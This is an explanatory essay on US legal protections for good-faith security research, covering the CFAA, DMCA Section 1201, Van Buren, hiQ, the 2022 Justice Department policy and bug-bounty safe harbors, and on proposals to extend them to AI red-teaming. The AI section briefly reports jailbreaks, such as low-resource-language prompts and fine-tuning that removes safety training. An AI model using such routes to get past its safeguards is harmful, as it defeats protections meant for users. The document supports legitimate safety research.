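# Legal protection for good-faith security research and its extension to AI testing

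## The laws that put security researchers at risk

Security researchers examine software, devices and online services for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Some work for the company that makes the product. Others are independent academics, consultants and hobbyists who choose their own targets, look for a way past the defenses and then tell the vendor, the public or both. In the United States, independent researchers often work without the vendor's permission, and two federal laws have given vendors and prosecutors grounds to treat that work as an offense. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law. The other is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.

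A vendor can have both legitimate and bad reasons to sue a researcher. Careless testing can knock a service offline or expose customers' data, and publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps criminals. But publication also embarrasses the vendor, and a lawyer's letter may delay it.

Since 2023, people who test AI systems for harmful or discriminatory behavior have cited this history in asking for the kind of protection that security researchers gradually obtained. Like those researchers, they often work without the developer's permission and under contracts that restrict testing.

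### What the anti-hacking law punishes

The provision that matters most to researchers, in Title 18, § 1030 of the U.S. Code, punishes anyone who obtains information from a "protected computer" by deliberately entering it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Practically every machine connected to the internet counts as a protected computer. The statute does not define "without authorization", and courts have mostly taken the phrase in its ordinary sense, as access with no permission at all. Exceeding authorized access means entering with permission and then obtaining or altering information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Obtaining the information is enough to violate the provision, even if the researcher damages and sells nothing.

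A first offense under this provision carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A repeat offender faces up to ten years. The statute exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no exception for research.

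The same law also lets private parties sue for compensation and an injunction within two years if a violation causes them damage or loss. A company will usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 in a one-year period, since the other grounds for suing involve harms such as physical injury, impaired medical care or damage to certain government computers. The law counts the cost of responding to the offense and assessing the damage as losses, so a company could include money it spent investigating a researcher's access to its systems. The provision excludes suits for negligent software design, so customers cannot use it to sue a vendor for leaving a flaw in its software, even though the vendor may sue the researcher who found it.

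The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority brought such a suit on August 8, 2008, against three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students had found weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's subway and planned to describe them at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The next day a federal judge ordered them not to give the talk. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, a second judge declined to extend the order. The authority had relied on a clause of the CFAA about transmitting information or code to a computer, and the judge doubted that the clause covered speaking to a room of people.

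### How a broken contract became a possible crime

Most online services set conditions in their terms of service, the contract users accept in order to use them. A site might require users to give their real names, for example, or forbid automated tools. On a broad reading of the CFAA, users are authorized to access the site only if they meet those conditions. A user who breaks one is no longer "entitled" to what the site displays, and on this reading commits an offense just by loading another page, because the page is information from a protected computer.

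Federal appeals courts disagreed about this reading, mostly in cases about disloyal employees. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) lists the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits among the courts that let the purpose of access determine whether it was authorized. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits applied the law only to people who got into computers or files that were off limits to them.

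Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, two computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether the ranking algorithms of hiring websites discriminate by race, gender or age. They planned an audit in which they would create profiles for fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. They would label the profiles and postings as fake so that no real applicant or employer wasted time on them. Their target sites, which included LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor, prohibited false information or fake accounts, so the audit would breach their contracts with the sites. In 2016 the two researchers and other plaintiffs challenged the CFAA in court before anyone had charged them, arguing that it chilled their freedom of speech.

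The government replied that nobody was likely to prosecute such a study, and pointed to charging guidance discouraging cases based on terms-of-service violations. But its lawyers still defended the legal theory, arguing that a homepage notice making further access conditional on even one term would be enough for liability. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that he did not expect a prosecution on similar facts, but that one was not "impossible". Mislove testified that he worried about the risk to his students. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (March 2020) that the researchers had good enough reason to fear prosecution to bring the case, because non-binding guidance is not a promise.

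Judge John Bates then rejected the theory. He reasoned that terms of service give poor notice of what is criminal because they are long, subject to change and seldom read, and that enforcing them through criminal law would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". In his reading, a user acts without authorization only by bypassing what he called an authentication gate, such as a password check that establishes who is entitled to enter. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass such a gate, because they would log in to accounts they had created themselves and pay where a site charged.

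The opinion is the most directly useful one for people who audit online systems, but it has little legal force. ZwillGen (2020), a law firm, noted that it does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges there either. Bates dismissed the constitutional claim as moot because he had decided that the plan was not a crime, so the researchers got a favorable interpretation of the law but no order restraining prosecutors. He also declined to say whether a cease-and-desist letter sent to a particular researcher would have changed the result.

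### Van Buren and the gates

The Supreme Court considered the CFAA's wording the following year in a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had valid credentials for a law enforcement database, which department policy allowed him to use only for police work. He ran a license-plate search for money, as the ABA Journal recounts in *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. Federal prosecutors won a conviction on the ground that he had exceeded his authorized access. The Department of Justice (2020) argued in its brief to the Court that the statute "unambiguously" covered searching a restricted database for personal profit.

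Much of the argument was about the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". Van Buren's lawyers said it referred to the method already named in the definition, using a computer that one has permission to access. On that reading, an officer who may look up license plates by computer is entitled to obtain them that way, whatever his motive. The government argued that "so" also covered the circumstances of the search, and the department did not allow officers to run searches in exchange for cash.

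On June 3, 2021, the Court sided with Van Buren by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the law covers people who obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases, but not people who misuse information otherwise available to them. The Congressional Research Service repeats the Court's example of a worker who has access to Folder Y but not Folder X. The worker commits no offense by opening Folder Y for a forbidden purpose, but may commit one by getting into Folder X. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter the system or the part of it in question.

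The majority also warned that if every breach of a computer-use policy is a crime, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals", a passage quoted in Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that someone who has permission to enter a property for one purpose but uses the entry for another is a trespasser, and he saw no reason to treat a computer differently.

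The Supreme Court was interpreting a federal statute, so its reading binds every court in the country, in civil suits as well as prosecutions. The Court held that a forbidden purpose does not turn permitted access into a violation. In footnote 8, the majority declined to decide whether authorization depends only on technological limits or also on limits "contained in contracts or policies".

Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found the footnote confusing because the rest of the opinion seemed to him to answer that question. A Congressional Research Service briefing set out several ways to read it. A contract might still count if it bars access to a whole area rather than access for a particular purpose. For example, an employer who forbids opening the games folder at all would have lowered a gate, even with no password on the folder. Or the test might be mostly technological,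 with written rules helping to show what a technical barrier means, as when a company sets a password and then shares it freely. The footnote might also leave room for earlier decisions in which a company revoked a user's permission by letter. The briefing noted that much of the opinion, which discusses hacking and trespass, weighs against giving contracts so much force.

The ruling protects researchers from the CFAA when they hold a valid account but break a rule about what to use it for. Schneier, a security expert, expected it to benefit security researchers, and the technology-policy blog Project DISCO went further in the title of its commentary, *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. But much security research involves getting past barriers meant to keep people out, by defeating a login page or reaching another customer's files to prove that it is possible.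 Under Barrett's test, someone who does this looks like any other intruder. The Court did not create a defense for good motives, which is why a 2022 Justice Department policy on charging such cases mattered to researchers.

### Public data and the hiQ litigation

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, considered computers that anyone can access in a dispute between two companies. hiQ Labs used automated programs to copy, or scrape, public LinkedIn profiles, and sold employers predictions about which of their employees might be recruited by competitors. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop and warning that further access would violate the CFAA and the DMCA, among other laws. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept the profiles open to it during the case. The Ninth Circuit upheld the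 order in 2019, and the Supreme Court later sent the case back to be reconsidered in light of *Van Buren*.

In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), Judge Marsha Berzon again reached the same result. Congress wrote the original 1984 act for a narrow set of government and financial computers closed to the public, and its committees compared the offense to breaking and entering. From this history, Berzon derived three kinds of computer system: those open to everyone, those that require authorization the user has, and those that require authorization the user lacks. A public web page is the first kind. In the language of *Van Buren*, its owner "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place", so blocking one visitor is a ban rather than a withdrawal of authorization.

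LinkedIn had relied on an earlier decision of the same court against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Berzon distinguished that case because the Facebook profiles were protected by a username and password. Under the two decisions, a researcher in the Ninth Circuit who receives a cease-and-desist letter probably does not commit a federal offense by continuing to read a public page, but may commit one by continuing to access a service that requires an account.

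The protection offered by *hiQ v. LinkedIn* is weaker than it sounds. Judge Berzon was reviewing a preliminary injunction, and held only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about whether the CFAA applied. She also noted that *Van Buren* had read the statute's civil provision to require technological harms, such as corrupted files, and that LinkedIn had alleged none. That reading makes the $5,000 loss threshold harder to meet for a company that mainly objects to someone having viewed its data.

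hiQ lost anyway. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement, a ruling described by Neuburger (2022), in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping*. The companies settled a month later. According to Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, hiQ, by then defunct, accepted a $500,000 judgment, a permanent ban on scraping the site in breach of its terms, and an order to delete its LinkedIn data and the code that collected it. It also agreed that LinkedIn "may establish liability" under the CFAA for its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. No court made that finding, so it sets no precedent. Still, it sits awkwardly beside *Sandvig*, where fake accounts were the whole research method and the judge saw no gate in a login open to anyone who signed up. No decision binding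 nationwide resolves the difference, and a company that cannot use the CFAA can still sue for breach of contract.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 can apply to researchers who never access anyone else's computer. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1201* forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Such a measure, called an access control, normally requires a key, a password or some other process to get at the work. Circumventing it means decrypting, bypassing, removing or disabling it without the copyright owner's authority. Separate clauses forbid making or distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention.

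Congress passed the law in 1998 with pirated films and music in mind, but computer programs are copyrighted works too. A manufacturer that encrypts the software in a car, an insulin pump or a voting machine puts an access control on it. A researcher who decrypts that software to look for flaws circumvents the control, even if she owns the device and never makes an infringing copy. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2016), a digital-rights group, complained to the Copyright Office that companies could use Section 1201 to pursue interests unrelated to copyright.

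Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1203*, a company that sues can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proving its losses. Willful violation for commercial advantage or private gain is a crime, and the U.S. Code's *Criminal offenses and penalties* section sets a maximum of five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offense.

In September 2000 a music-industry consortium invited the public to try to defeat its new technologies for marking and protecting digital recordings. Edward Felten, a computer scientist then at Princeton, and his colleagues defeated several of them and wrote a paper explaining how. In April 2001 a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America warned them by letter that publishing it could expose them to action under the DMCA, and they withdrew the paper from a conference that month. They then asked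 a federal court in New Jersey to declare that they had a right to publish. The industry said that it had no intention of suing, and the team presented the paper in August. The judge dismissed the case in November, leaving no ruling that would protect other researchers. In 2017 Felten and Halderman, another computer scientist, petitioned the Copyright Office to renew and modify a temporary exemption for security research.

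Security researchers needed a temporary exemption because the permanent ones fit their work badly. Subsection (f) of the statute allows reverse engineering, but only to make one program work with another. Subsection (g) covers encryption research and requires a good-faith effort to get permission first. Subsection (j) covers "security testing", but defines it as work done "with the authorization of the owner or operator" of the computer. A 1998 House report, quoted by Digital Law Online, compares this to testing a lock, which requires the owner's consent once the lock is installed on someone else's door. An independent researcher who wants to examine a system that someone else runs needs the same consent, and the owner who would have to give it may have the most to lose from the result.

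Besides permission, a court deciding whether the exception applies must consider whether the tester used the findings solely to promote the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer. That makes publication risky, although researchers publish to warn other users and put pressure on slow vendors. The exception also does not cover testing that breaks any other applicable law, explicitly including the CFAA. Any uncertainty about gates and contracts under the CFAA therefore applies to Section 1201 as well.

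The Copyright Office came to accept much of this criticism. In a 2017 study it concluded that the authorization requirement limits the exception, as Rapid7's *Copyright Office Calls for New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* (2017) reported. The Office suggested easing the requirement, while Rapid7, a security company, wanted Congress to delete it. The Office also suggested widening the definition of security testing and dropping or clarifying the list of factors, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Copyright Office Realizes The DMCA Fucks With Security Research*. It did not propose to rebuild the law, and its *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 1201* called the law's overall structure sound. Congress has not adopted the suggestions, and the exception in subsection (j) still requires the owner's or operator's permission.

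## How good-faith security research came to be protected

Security researchers gained legal protection without an act of Congress. The Copyright Office recommended a temporary exemption from Section 1201 in 2015 and wider versions in 2018 and 2021. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against good-faith researchers. Meanwhile, companies published promises not to sue people who test their systems under stated rules. The exemption, the prosecution policy and one widely used company promise define good-faith security research in almost the same words.

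### What counts as good-faith research

The definition of good-faith security research dates from the first exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office (2015) described it as accessing a computer program solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a setting designed to avoid harm, and using the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

The word "solely" applies to the reason for accessing the system. A consultant who enters a payroll system both to look for flaws and to see what a rival earns does not qualify. In 2018, researchers asked the Copyright Office to remove the word because it made them unsure of their legal position. The Office kept it, finding no evidence that it had hindered legitimate work.

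The definition does not say what a "security flaw or vulnerability" is. In 2021 petitioners wanted the exemption to mention privacy research explicitly, such as tests of whether a device leaks its owner's data. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) thought this unnecessary because the exemption was already broad and not limited to particular kinds of flaw. But the flaw still has to be in security. Wilson and Mislove's audit of hiring websites looked for discrimination, which a ranking algorithm can produce even on a secure site.

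The condition about harm concerns how the researcher designs the work. As worded, it would not necessarily disqualify a researcher if an accident happened during a carefully planned test, but it might disqualify one who ran a reckless test, even if nobody got hurt.

The last condition, on the use of the results, is looser than the first. The results need only serve security or safety "primarily", so a researcher may also use them for an academic publication, a consultant's reputation or a reward. This condition replaced a stricter proposal from manufacturers, who had asked in 2015 for a rule requiring researchers to tell the developer first and allow time for a repair. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, favored responsible disclosure but found opinion too divided to write a standard for it.

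### The temporary exemption from Section 1201

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular classes of copyrighted works from Section 1201's ban on bypassing access controls, a mechanism Congress called "fail-safe". The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who must consult the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Petitioners have to show that the ban probably hinders a use that does not infringe copyright, or probably will within the next three years. Opponents reply in writing, and the Copyright Office holds hearings. For security research, the Register concluded that copying and examining the software was likely to be fair use.

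An exemption covers only the act of bypassing the lock. The Librarian cannot grant exemptions from the separate ban on making and distributing circumvention tools, so a researcher who may lawfully break the encryption on her own insulin pump still takes a legal risk if she publishes the program that does it.

The exemption also expires after three years. Petitioners once had to prove their case from scratch each time. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2018) describes a shorter procedure, in which petitioners summarize the continuing need and sign a declaration that nothing material has changed. If nobody offers meaningful opposition, the Register can rely on the earlier evidence. A request to widen an exemption still goes through the full process.

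In the 2015 proceeding, academic researchers asked for an exemption covering software on all systems and devices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked for one covering vehicles, and a coalition of patients and researchers for one covering medical implants. Carmakers, medical-device companies and software trade groups objected that manufacturers often authorized outside research anyway and that publishing flaws would help attackers. The federal agencies responsible for transport, the environment and medical devices also had reservations, while NTIA supported the broadest version.

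The Register's compromise covered only voting machines, motorized land vehicles, devices designed mainly for individual consumers, and implantable medical devices that no patient was using or would use. She found too little evidence to include systems such as nuclear power plants and air traffic control. Researchers had to work in a "controlled environment" and could not violate any other law. They also had to wait twelve months before starting work on anything except voting machines. The delay was meant to give other agencies time to respond, but it used up a third of the exemption's three-year term.

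Three years later Felten and Halderman, represented by a law clinic at the University of Colorado (TLPC), asked for changes to the exemption. TLPC's account, *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, says that the list of devices excluded research on building automation, avionics and traffic control, and that the word "controlled" seemed to confine researchers to laboratories. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of many of the changes. The Office dropped the list and the word "controlled". According to Rapid7 (2018), this made it easier to test in live environments, though disabling a car on a highway was still not allowed.

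With the list gone, the Office needed a rule for systems that researchers cannot acquire. Since 2018 the exemption has covered research on "a lawfully acquired device or machine" on which the program runs, or on a computer, system or network "with the authorization of the owner or operator". Someone who buys a router or a used voting machine can break its access controls without asking the manufacturer. She does not have to own the copy of the software inside, which matters because the Office was not convinced that researchers generally do. But the software behind a bank's website runs on servers she cannot acquire, so she needs the operator's permission, much as she would under the permanent exception in subsection (j).

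The 2018 text still withdrew protection from anyone who broke another law. Rapid7 (2021) argued to the U.S. Copyright Office that a researcher could lose the exemption by inadvertently violating the CFAA, which has large gray areas, or something as remote as the electrical code or China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities. The Justice Department wanted to keep the reference to the CFAA in 2018, but in 2021 it supported removing the condition. The Office agreed and replaced the condition with a statement that the exemption gives no protection against claims under other laws. A researcher who violates the CFAA can still face a case under that law, but the violation no longer exposes her to another under Section 1201. The Office refused in the same proceeding to drop the requirement of lawful acquisition.

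Nobody opposed renewing the exemption in 2024, according to the Federal Register notice (2024), and petitioners pointed to research on voting machines, smartphones and devices used in finance. The exemption now runs until October 2027. In the same round, the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for AI research, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

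Even people who welcome the results have criticized the need to return every three years. Cory Doctorow, an author and activist quoted in Motherboard's *Feds Expand Security Researchers' Ability to Hack Without Going to Jail*, called the process a small but important step but said, "It's not enough." He wanted Congress to clarify the DMCA itself.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

The copyright exemption did not limit liability under the CFAA. The Department of Justice issued guidelines for charging CFAA cases in 2014 and made them public two years later because of the lawsuit that became *Sandvig*, as The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016) recounts. On May 19, 2022, the department replaced them with the first written federal policy directing prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. In its announcement,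 it said that it had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime".

Under the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of the manual for federal prosecutors, a prosecutor "should decline prosecution" if the available evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The policy attributes its definition of such research to the Register's 2021 recommendation, but its wording differs from that of the copyright regulation. It refers to accessing a computer rather than a computer program, and to research that promotes the safety of "online services" as well as devices. It also omits the copyright regulation's condition that the researcher must not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates infringement.

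The policy's example of bad faith is someone who looks for security holes to extort the owners of the devices or services. The policy does not say when a request for money becomes extortion, so the position is less clear for a researcher who reports a flaw to a company with no bounty program and asks whether it pays for such reports. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge, and that section can advise them on how the research provision applies.

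The department has a separate rule for people who only break a website's terms of service, whether or not they are doing research. After *Van Buren*, it says it will not charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for violating the terms of a web service open to the general public, including one with free or paid registration. It also will not argue that a breach automatically cancelled the user's permission. Its examples of such violations include creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, as Wilson and Mislove had planned to do.

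The policy also gives prosecutors an answer to the question the Supreme Court left open in footnote 8. Its charging test requires that computer code or configuration, rather than a contract, divide the permitted areas of a computer from the forbidden ones. The accompanying comment keeps a narrow exception for contracts that bar a person from particular files or accounts in all circumstances.

If a company expressly revokes permission, for example in an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the recipient receives and understands, the department will treat further access as unauthorized. The instruction to decline cases about good-faith security research contains no exception for people who have received such a letter, although a prosecutor might cite the letter as evidence of bad faith. Someone auditing a site for discrimination, however, relies mainly on the passage about terms of service,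 and a company can remove most of that protection by sending a letter.

The policy is also only an instruction from the department to its own lawyers. It states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a defendant could not use it to get a charge dismissed. Judge Bates had seen the same weakness in the earlier guidelines. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws, or prevent companies from suing under the CFAA.

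LexBlog adds that "solely" leaves prosecutors free to pursue research they think had mixed motives, and that a later administration could reverse the policy on its own. It also suggests that the policy might increase the risk of civil suits, because declining to prosecute research implies that the CFAA technically applies to it. That worry seems overstated, because companies were making the same argument long before 2022. The concern about mixed motives is more serious for people who find flaws for a living, though Morrison Foerster, in *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, expects work done under a bug bounty program to qualify.

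### What companies promise

A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within its stated scope. Many organizations that don't pay for reports still publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for testing their systems and reporting flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to publish such policies in 2020. Morrison Foerster quotes its warning that without clear assurances "researchers may fear legal reprisal" and that some might not report flaws at all. In 2015, General Motors and John Deere opposed an exemption for research on vehicle software. HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure and bounty programs for others, lists both among the organizations that now offer legal protection to researchers.

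These programs usually ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and holds back publication while the vendor fixes it. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that the vendor cannot delay forever. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* describes a successful case in which Pen Test Partners, a security firm, found flaws that exposed the private data of people using Peloton's exercise equipment, and Peloton fixed them before the firm published its report in May 2021. Neither the copyright exemption nor the charging policy sets a deadline, so researchers and vendors must agree on the timing themselves.

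A company can protect researchers from prosecution under the CFAA, as well as from a lawsuit, because the law lets whoever controls a computer authorize people to access it. A promise not to sue leaves the access unauthorized, so a prosecutor could in principle still bring a case. If the company instead declares the research authorized, there is no unauthorized access to prosecute, even though the company cannot bind the government. The Justice Department's policy also rules out charging someone with access "without authorization" if a person entitled to grant permission had authorized them.

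The same declaration helps under Section 1201, which allows a researcher to bypass a digital lock with the copyright owner's consent. A company often runs software whose copyright belongs to someone else, and it cannot consent on the owner's behalf. But its permission as operator meets the temporary exemption's authorization requirement, so the researcher may still be protected if she meets the other conditions.

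GitHub, which hosts software projects, combines these steps in its bug bounty terms. It declares research that follows its policy "authorized" under the CFAA, the DMCA and state laws such as section 502(c) of California's Penal Code. It also waives its own DMCA claims for systems within the program's scope and suspends any site rules that would conflict with the research.

When each company writes its own version of these terms, researchers have to interpret many slightly different documents. In August 2018 Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, and Amit Elazari, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, launched disclose.io, a collection of standard terms that anyone can copy. Bugcrowd (2018) presented it as an open-source project independent of any vendor. The project's standard clause, *Safe Harbor*, authorizes research under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention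 laws, waives conflicting terms of service, and forgives accidental violations made in good faith. A clinic at New York University later updated disclose.io's template for companies to reflect *Van Buren*. According to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Leading Cybersecurity NGO and NYU TLP Clinic Collaborate*, the clinic also wrote an agreement with terms more favorable to researchers, which they can use when they report a flaw.

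HackerOne launched its own standard text, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, on November 16, 2022, six months after the Justice Department's policy. Computer Weekly reported that Kayak, GitLab and Yahoo tried it first. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* repeats the department's definition almost word for word. A company that adopts it treats research meeting that definition as authorized and promises not to sue or report the researcher, including for bypassing technical protections on systems in scope. The promise applies while the program is active, and the company asks researchers to make a good-faith effort to follow the program's guidelines. HackerOne now turns the statement on by default for new programs, and in January 2026 it added a separate version for AI research.

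Companies differ over who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. GitHub reserves "the sole right" to determine whether a violation of its policy was accidental or in good faith. HackerOne argues that an organization should not decide this alone, and that if it and the researcher cannot agree, they should look to common practice in the field. It also says that a company should not retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified. HackerOne's position is better for researchers, because a company embarrassed by a report is unlikely to judge its author fairly.

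No company can authorize access to a computer that belongs to someone else. An online shop may process its payments through another firm, and a tester who follows a flaw from the shop's pages into that firm's system is no longer covered by the shop's permission. The disclose.io clause covers only legal claims that the adopting organization controls. If an outside company sues, the organization promises to make known that the researcher followed its policy, which may help her in court but does not end the case.

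GitHub tries to reduce this risk when a report involves another company's service. It withholds the researcher's identity unless she agrees in writing to share it, and it passes on other details only after the other company commits in writing not to take legal action against her. GitHub acknowledges in its terms that a court could still order it to hand over information.

| Protection | Whom it binds | Conduct it covers | Risk that remains |
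|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 exemption | Copyright owners and prosecutors, in cases about bypassing an access control | Good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator authorizes it | Claims under the CFAA, contracts and other laws; the ban on distributing tools; expiry in October 2027 without renewal |
| Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors, though defendants cannot enforce it | Good-faith security research; also mere breaches of a public website's terms of service | State prosecution, civil suits, disputes about motive, reversal by a later administration |
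| Company promise | The company that makes it | Research that follows the program's rules and stays within its scope | Claims by third parties, testing outside the scope, disagreement about good faith |

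## The case for protecting AI testers in the same way

The copyright exemption, the charging policy and most company promises protect people who look for security flaws. But an AI system can fail badly without having a security flaw. A chatbot may give instructions for making a weapon, or describe one ethnic group more harshly than another, without anyone breaking into it. Researchers usually test for such failures through ordinary accounts, under terms of service that forbid them to request the outputs they are looking for.

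### What outsiders find and what deters them

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the founding statement of the case for protection. Twenty-three researchers, many of whom had tested AI systems themselves, published it in March 2024. The paper widened the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research to cover research into any unwanted behavior that a developer's usage policy forbids.

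Supporters of protecting AI testers argued that a developer's safety team is too small and too uniform to anticipate what users around the world will type. Outsiders had already found serious flaws in released systems. Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by writing prompts in languages with little online text. Qi and colleagues showed that customers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on examples the customer supplies. Companies invite some outside testers, but they have a reason to choose friendly ones.

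The threat of losing an account deters this work more directly than the threat of a lawsuit. A researcher banned from a social network can often still read its public posts, but the leading AI models generally answer only account holders, so a researcher who loses an account over one experiment can no longer do any other research on that model. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but described one case that was already public. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23 co-authors, had shown with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and bans on credit cards and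 email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user's knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

There was less evidence of legal action against testers. The paper cited *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. In trying to have the suit dismissed, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

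Researchers respond by choosing safer subjects, such as harmful text instead of harmful images, or by sharing results only with close contacts. Many work on models they can download and run themselves, because no company can cut off their access. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some also fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test. These accounts come from informal conversations among the 23 and their colleagues, who admitted that the sample leaves out anyone the risks had deterred completely. They are evidence of the fear, but not of how much research it has prevented. The group also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

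The last part of the argument comes from security research, where protection depends on conduct, so a researcher who extorts a company or destroys its data loses her protection. Abdo and colleagues, who proposed a safe harbor for social media research in 2022, argued that protection with such conditions would enable no more abuse than having no protection. People who mean harm already ignore the terms of service, and the people most likely to obey them are those who would have reported what they found. This reasoning works well for lawsuits, because a company can examine a researcher's conduct afterwards and sue if she broke the conditions. It is harder to apply to blocking accounts, because a company may have to decide whether to block a user before it knows who she is.

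### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers in early 2024 and found that none fully protected research into model behavior.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave some reason for blocking a prompt | Offered appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
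| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Security only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but allowed adversarial testing if users reported the results | No | No | No |

OpenAI had added "academic model safety research" to its promise that January, after reading a draft of the paper, but the exact scope remained unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the original group, found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protections, although many companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

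The group proposed two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, which extends the standard promises in security research, such as authorization under the CFAA, to research on model behavior. In return, researchers would accept the usual duties, including giving the company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. A company cannot make every test lawful, because generating certain images is a crime in some places whatever the purpose. The group therefore asked governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, protection for that work.

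The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, is a company's promise not to suspend or block the accounts of researchers who meet stated conditions. The company would also agree not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Universities and nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, with each institution issuing access keys to its own people and answering for any misuse the company traced to those keys. Another option is to let researchers appeal suspensions through a process with published criteria.

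An appendix to the paper combines the two. Researchers would register their identity, topic and timetable before starting. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the violations matched her plan and whether she had broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

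Above all, Longpre and colleagues wanted to prevent companies from being the sole judges of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had both reserved. In a legal dispute, the researcher would have to justify her conduct to a court. To protect researchers' accounts, the group wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, to help decide which institutions qualify. That would limit corporate favoritism, but it would probably exclude Southen, the group's best example, unless an institution sponsored him.

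### Reporting flaws and auditing companies

A safe harbor that requires researchers to report flaws works only if they have somewhere to report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) called for better ways for third parties to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) then surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that the developers' channels existed.

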